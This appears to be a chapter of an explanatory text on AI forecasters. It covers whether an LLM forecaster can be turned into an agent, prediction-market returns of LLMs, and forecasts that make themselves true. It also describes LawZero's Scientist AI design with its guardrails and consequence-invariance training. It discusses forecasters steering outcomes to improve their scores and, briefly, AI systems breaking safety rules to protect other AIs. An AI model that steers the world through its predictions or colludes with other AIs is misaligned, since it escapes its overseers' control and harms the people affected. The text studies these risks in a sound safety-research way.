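Betting avoids most of these difficulties, so Gu and colleagues' study of 18 models best shows how forecasting skill turns into success at a task when a separate formula chooses the actions.

Their theorem explains why accuracy and profit can come apart. Let $p$ be the forecast and $q$ the market price, and suppose the bettor buys $2(p-q)$ contracts, or bets against the event if this is negative. If the bet doesn't move the price, the expected profit is

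$$\underbrace{B_q-B_p}_{\text{advantage in accuracy}}+\underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{disagreement}},$$

where $B_p$ and $B_q$ are the expected Brier scores of the forecast and the price. Take the earlier example of a forecast of 90 percent, a price of 0.50 and a true chance of 60 percent. The forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.33 and the price 0.25, so the first term is −0.08. The second is 0.16. The bettor buys 0.8 contracts and expects a profit of 0.08, even though the market is more accurate.

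This rule makes a profit in expectation if the forecaster is more accurate than the market and the bet doesn't move the price too much. If the price is exactly right, a forecaster that disagrees with it loses $(p-q)^2$ in accuracy, and the expected profit is zero. Gu and colleagues prove that essentially no other kind of rule guarantees an expected profit to a more accurate forecaster, although different accuracy scores lead to different versions of the rule.

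The table splits the simulated returns of five forecasters in the same way, as percentages of the money spent. The letters mark different prompts.

| Forecaster | From accuracy | From disagreement | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (C) | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3 |

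The three most accurate models also earned the most, so accuracy and profit are linked. But Claude Fable 5 earned 10 points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro despite a slightly larger advantage in accuracy, because it disagreed with the market less strongly. Both are among the best forecasters in the study, and most of the 18 models lost money. Yang and colleagues also found, in an earlier set of models, that the ranking depended on whether they compared accuracy, calibration or returns.

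It also matters whether a model is right when its forecast differs from the market price. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus stayed close to the market price in about 90 percent of their forecasts, and won about as often when their forecasts were further from it. They were no more accurate than the market overall, but returned 14 and 18 percent. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 won less often the further their forecasts were from the market price, and lost 4 and 9 percent.

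Gu and colleagues also ran a small test with real money, using Gemini 3 to make the forecasts and the formula to set the stakes. The account grew from 200 to 361 dollars in 26 days, over 236 orders. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return falls from 80 to 24 percent, so a few bets account for most of the profit. One author works for Kalshi, the exchange where the test took place.

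The test does show that a language model, a one-line rule and a scaffold that checks the markets every two hours are enough to make a working trader. The model never chose how much to bet. Models don't reliably choose good stakes, as in the World Cup test, so an engineer may get better actions from the forecaster by not letting it set the size of its bets.

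## Whether a forecaster can be kept from acting

Gu and colleagues turned a forecaster into a trader by adding only a one-line betting rule and a program that placed the orders. A common argument against relying on safe forecasters generalises from cases like this, and it has three premises.

1. A developer can train a strong predictor without giving it a goal.
2. Adding a goal and a search procedure to that predictor produces an agent.
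3. Someone will gain by adding them.

If all three are true, a safe forecaster is one step from being an agent, even if its own developer never takes that step.

### Tools and agents

The debate is older than large language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised an AI safety organisation for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. He wrote that both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but an agent carries it out, while a tool only shows the user the result. Google Maps, for example, finds a fast route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

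Karnofsky's tool already has an objective, a world model and a planner, so it lacks only a way to carry out its plans. A pure forecaster also lacks an objective and a planner. Evidence that tools easily become agents therefore doesn't establish whether forecasters do too.

In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy supported the third premise by arguing that the owners of an AI that only answers questions would be tempted to let it act. One of their examples is high-frequency trading, in which programs make decisions within fractions of a second. A firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose to firms that didn't.

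The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that agents will also be more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the time, so it learns faster than a system that can't. This is probably the best reply to the first premise. A developer may be able to train a good predictor without a goal, but the best predictor may be one that acts to learn. Still, such a system might act only to choose what to read or calculate, like a forecaster with a search tool.

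The second premise holds for only some tasks. It fails for the electronic lock and the log of the expert's trades. It holds for playing Minecraft and moving a robot arm, where video predictors needed only modest additions once people had done the exploring.

The best reply to the third premise is that someone who wants to turn a forecaster into an agent also needs access to it, often for a large number of queries. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner made 8,000 predictions to choose each movement of the robot. A company that kept its forecaster on its own servers could notice or limit that many queries. It would lose this protection if someone stole the model or a competitor published a similar one.

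Companies already sell capable agents, so a forecaster turned into an agent adds much danger only if it is more capable than those agents. In that case, the same forecaster might help people control existing agents or do research that makes them safer.

### Asking a predictor for useful work

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues propose a way to get useful work from a predictor without adding a planner. A user gives the model an observation and asks it to predict what else would be observed if the observation were true. For example, the user could describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the paper the researcher writes a year later. To predict the paper well, the model has to work out much of the research.

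Hubinger and colleagues treat a model's training data as the output of a camera. The model predicts what the camera will show, which may differ from what is true. If a developer added a search for the plan that would show the largest number of happy people on camera, the search might find a plan that only makes people look happy. They therefore avoid using the predictor for planning unless someone can find out what information it contains about the world behind the camera.

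Predicting a researcher is dangerous for a different reason. The model infers whatever hidden facts best explain the observation, and the best explanation for very good research may be that an AI wrote it. Suppose AI systems carry out 5 percent of projects and achieve a certain breakthrough in one project out of 10, while people achieve it in one out of 1,000. If the user asks for a paper with that breakthrough, the chance that the model will imitate an AI is

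$$\frac{0.05\times0.1}{0.05\times0.1+0.95\times0.001}\approx84\%.$$

A forecaster that imitates another AI might imitate a malicious one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* recommends asking instead for predictions of people doing complex tasks in a world without such AIs. Such a world was easier to specify in 2023 than it is in late 2026, when a realistic forecast of almost any research project includes AI.

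The proposal also assumes that the model chooses each output only to predict as accurately as possible, never to make its later predictions easier. A model that optimized for its later accuracy could start repeating a single word, because the rest of the text would then be easy to predict. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward this, since the next word comes from a recorded text whatever the model predicted. But even a model that chooses each output only for that output's accuracy can have an incentive to influence the world.

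### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a respected forecaster publishes the probability that depositors will start a run on a bank this month. A forecast of 70 percent or more frightens them and makes a run 95 percent likely. Any lower forecast leaves the probability at 50 percent.

Two forecasts are correct after publication, 0.95 and 0.50. Machine learning researchers call this *performative prediction*, and they call a forecast that remains correct after publication a *fixed point*. If $p(f)$ is the chance of a run after a forecast of $f$, the expected Brier score is

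$$\underbrace{p(f)\,\big(1-p(f)\big)}_{\text{unpredictability}}+\underbrace{\big(f-p(f)\big)^2}_{\text{error in the forecast}}.$$

The second term is zero for both fixed points. The first is 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.95 and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.50, where lower is better. A system that optimises its score across outcomes would therefore forecast 0.95 and cause the run. Even a forecast of 0.70, which is 25 percentage points too low once depositors react, has an expected score of 0.11, which is better than the score for 0.50.

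The Brier score normally rewards honesty because the forecaster can't change how predictable the outcome is. When publishing a forecast affects the outcome, the forecaster can improve its expected score by making the outcome more predictable. It can do this without planning for later forecasts, so the assumption in *Conditioning Predictive Models* doesn't rule it out unless "the best prediction" also excludes the effects of publishing it.

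Whether a real system would learn to do this depends on how its developers train it.

| Training set-up | Incentive to cause the run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predict archived events from a fixed dataset | None | The model's forecasts can't affect events that have already happened |
| Publish forecasts, then fit the next version to the outcomes | None, but the forecasts can settle at 0.95 | Fitting moves each forecast towards what happened |
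| Keep whichever version was most accurate after publication | Yes | The version that causes runs has the better record |
| Use the score after publication as a reward in reinforcement learning | Yes | Training tries different forecasts and reinforces those that score well |
| Train the model to minimise the future error it anticipates | Yes, even without feedback | The model can work out which forecast will make the world predictable |

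In the second set-up, the result depends on the first version's forecast. If it forecasts 0.80, runs follow 95 percent of the time, so the next version forecasts 0.95 and later versions do the same. If it forecasts 0.60, that leads to a forecast of 0.50. Training can therefore produce a run even though nothing in it favours one.

The third set-up is the easiest to adopt by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) warns specifically against choosing between saved versions of a model by their errors after deployment. A developer who follows this advice can still face the same pressure if customers choose between competing forecasters by their published records, because they will favour the one that causes runs.

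### Identifying the world or overwriting it

Csaky (2026) writes in *Prediction and Empowerment* that an agent can predict perfectly either by identifying the hidden state that determines the future or by overwriting it, which makes the future depend on the agent's own actions.

Suppose an agent has to predict the final positions of four switches, and it doesn't know their current positions. It can inspect the switches and report what it saw, or it can turn them all off without looking and predict that they will be off. Both predictions are correct, but in the second case the agent still doesn't know how the switches were originally set.

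In Csaky's test with a 4-bit hidden state, an agent that minimised only its final prediction error chose to overwrite that state. When it then needed the original state, it had a 1 in 16 chance of success, the same as guessing. An agent also rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the hidden state succeeded every time.

Csaky also proves that an agent that perfectly predicts the final state must know at least as much about the original state as the final state preserves. If the agent turns off three switches and leaves a fourth alone, it must know the fourth's position. Perfect accuracy therefore shows only that the agent knows about the parts of the world it left alone.

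The bank forecaster changes part of what it is predicting by publishing its number. A tester can't detect this from the score alone, because a forecaster that had found 95 percent of runs to be inevitable would have the same score. To tell the two apart, Csaky suggests restricting what the agent can do and checking whether its predictions still hold. For the bank, a tester could publish a random half of the forecasts and keep the rest sealed until the month ends.

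| Forecaster | Brier score when published | Brier score when sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always forecasts 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.4525 |

A system that knew which forecasts the tester would seal could forecast 0.50 for those and avoid the bad score. The tester should therefore also compare how often banks with published forecasts and banks with sealed ones suffer runs. If 95 percent of the first group do and only 50 percent of the second, publication is causing runs, whether or not the system knew which forecasts would be sealed. Nobody should try this test on real banks, but a developer could use harmless events or simulated depositors.

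### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to build a forecaster without such incentives. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation behind it, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) divides agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero wants a system with as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. Such a system could accurately predict that someone will lie to gain power, without choosing its predictions to gain anything itself.

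The first step is to change the training data. A language model that reads "the Earth is flat" many times learns to write it. LawZero's developers would instead record that a certain website made this claim on a certain date. The model then has to judge whether the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it. Users would phrase questions in the form the data reserve for facts, so that the model answers with what is probably true instead of what a person would probably write. The developers hope this will also stop the model from picking up human drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating such drives could explain why some AI systems have broken safety rules to protect other AIs.

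The finished system would have several parts.

- The Predictor gives the probability that a statement is true in a given context. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed dataset.
- The Explainer proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning for the Predictor to evaluate.
- The scaffold contains any goals the system needs, in code that people can inspect.
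- The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer or action would raise the risk of harm, and blocks it if the increase is too large.

In control terms, the Predictor would be the estimator and the world model, and the scaffold would contain the entire objective. The guardrail could also monitor other companies' agents. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates what would happen if someone deployed it.

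For performative predictions, Bengio and colleagues would have the Predictor make a separate prediction for each number the system might publish. In the bank example, it would predict a run with probability 0.95 if the system publishes 0.95, and with probability 0.50 if the system publishes 0.50. The scaffold then chooses between these fixed points by a written rule. If the probability of a run is also 0.50 when nothing is published, publishing 0.95 raises the log-odds of a run by 2.94, and a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block it.

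Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the prediction that commits the least about the future, while Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose the one with the lowest risk of harm. Both rules select 0.50 here. But suppose a forecast of 0.10 or less would reassure depositors and cut the chance of a run to 5 percent. The first rule would still select 0.50, while the second would select 0.05. The second rule prevents more runs, but following it means using forecasts to steer the world. Scientist AI's advantage is that people can see and debate the choice of rule, whereas ordinary training might settle it without anyone noticing.

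### How the training is meant to keep goals out

Bengio and colleagues require *consequence invariance*, which means that developers must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor in training for what its published answers would cause. Developers who later observe those effects may add them to the next version's dataset as ordinary records.

The formal condition uses symmetry. Suppose a number goes up or down by one each day, and the published forecast of a rise becomes the true chance of a rise, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. A Predictor could steer the number towards 5 by forecasting 75 percent whenever the number is below 5 and 25 percent whenever it is above, and its forecasts would still be perfectly calibrated. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't do this, because it has to treat up and down alike. Its forecast of a rise at −3 must equal its forecast of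 a fall at 3, but steering towards 5 requires 75 percent for the first and 25 percent for the second. It could still steer the number towards 0, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

A Predictor could also become dangerous by chance. The main safety theorem limits the probability of this at any point in training:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

$R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss. $C$ is the largest factor by which training raises that fraction. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

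The theorem is a short calculation, so the safety case depends on whether $R$ and $C$ are small. In the paper's example, a particular harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot makes 10,000 wrong judgements, 100 for each of 100 users. If 1 percent of Predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

Errors in neural networks often have shared causes, however. If one Predictor in a thousand wrongly learned that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, that mistake could cause all 10,000 errors, and $R$ would be at least 0.001. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only illustrative and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also say that nobody can directly compute $R$ or $C$ in practice, and that experiments could refute, but not prove, a claim that $R$ is small.

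The argument that training won't reward steering is stronger than the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare, because it follows largely from how the training is designed. The argument about rarity depends on properties of neural networks that nobody has measured.

### What LawZero concedes

The July 2026 paper proposes a design and gives a conditional safety argument for it. It specifies what converting the training data must achieve but does not give a complete algorithm, and it leaves empirical validation for later. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way and that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales.

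The safety argument covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor. It doesn't cover people misusing an honest Predictor, agents built around it, or several Predictors interacting. *AI Safety* therefore presents Scientist AI as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

Fornasiere and colleagues say that access will have to be restricted and regulated. They hope a public version could be safe if it answered only factual questions and did not predict what agents would do. For example, a user couldn't ask how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. A second copy of the system would screen questions for likely harm. These limits prevent a user from getting a recipe by asking what an expert would do, but the user could still search for one by asking many separate questions about which reactions work. The screening would have to check these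 questions together, since each might look harmless on its own.

A working Predictor would also remove several of the usual obstacles to building an agent. Many forecasters don't distinguish observing an action from taking one, or they give a single best guess whose errors a planner can exploit. The Predictor is supposed to answer questions about interventions correctly and give honest probabilities over rival theories, which is what a planner most needs from a world model. Someone who stole it would still need an objective and a search procedure, but the second premise would be closer to the truth than it is for today's models.

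### What a forecaster without experiments cannot learn

Scientist AI would not run experiments. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compares it to a theoretical scientist who only tries to understand the data. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, Scientist AI averages their predictions and has no drive to find out which is right.

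Suppose there are two theories about a new treatment, one predicting that 90 percent of patients will recover and the other 10 percent. The forecaster gives each patient a 50 percent chance of recovery, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. If a doctor treats one patient and reports the result, the forecast for the next patient becomes 82 percent if the first recovered and 18 percent if not, and the expected score falls to 0.148. More computation on the old data can't produce this improvement, because both theories fit those data. Csaky proves that new evidence can settle such a question only if it contains at least as many bits of information as are missing, which is one bit for two equally likely theories.

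This limit doesn't apply to questions that can in principle be answered from existing data. A forecaster could prove theorems or find overlooked patterns in old studies without running experiments. It could also learn from new events as they happen. But because it would make no use of the dual effect, it would not learn what untried actions would do, just as the crew never discovered its dead engine.

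People can run the missing experiments, which keeps the decision outside the forecaster but slows learning. Bengio says that the predictions could later help plan the experiments, and a scaffold could rank the options by how much each would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty. Treating one patient would provide about 0.53 bits of information on average. If people always ran the top-ranked experiment without checking it, they would in effect be the interface through which an agent acts.

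Ignorance about untried actions is a particular problem for a guardrail because capable agents will propose such actions. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and a proposed action has a 4 percent chance of serious harm under one and no chance under the other. An honest forecaster puts the risk at 2 percent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 percent blocks the action. Nobody sees what the action would have done, so the next version of the forecaster is just as uncertain. This cycle resembles the turn-off phenomenon, which can stop a cautious controller from learning. The guardrail will keep blocking the action, even if it is harmless, unless someone tests the action in a contained setting or finds other evidence.
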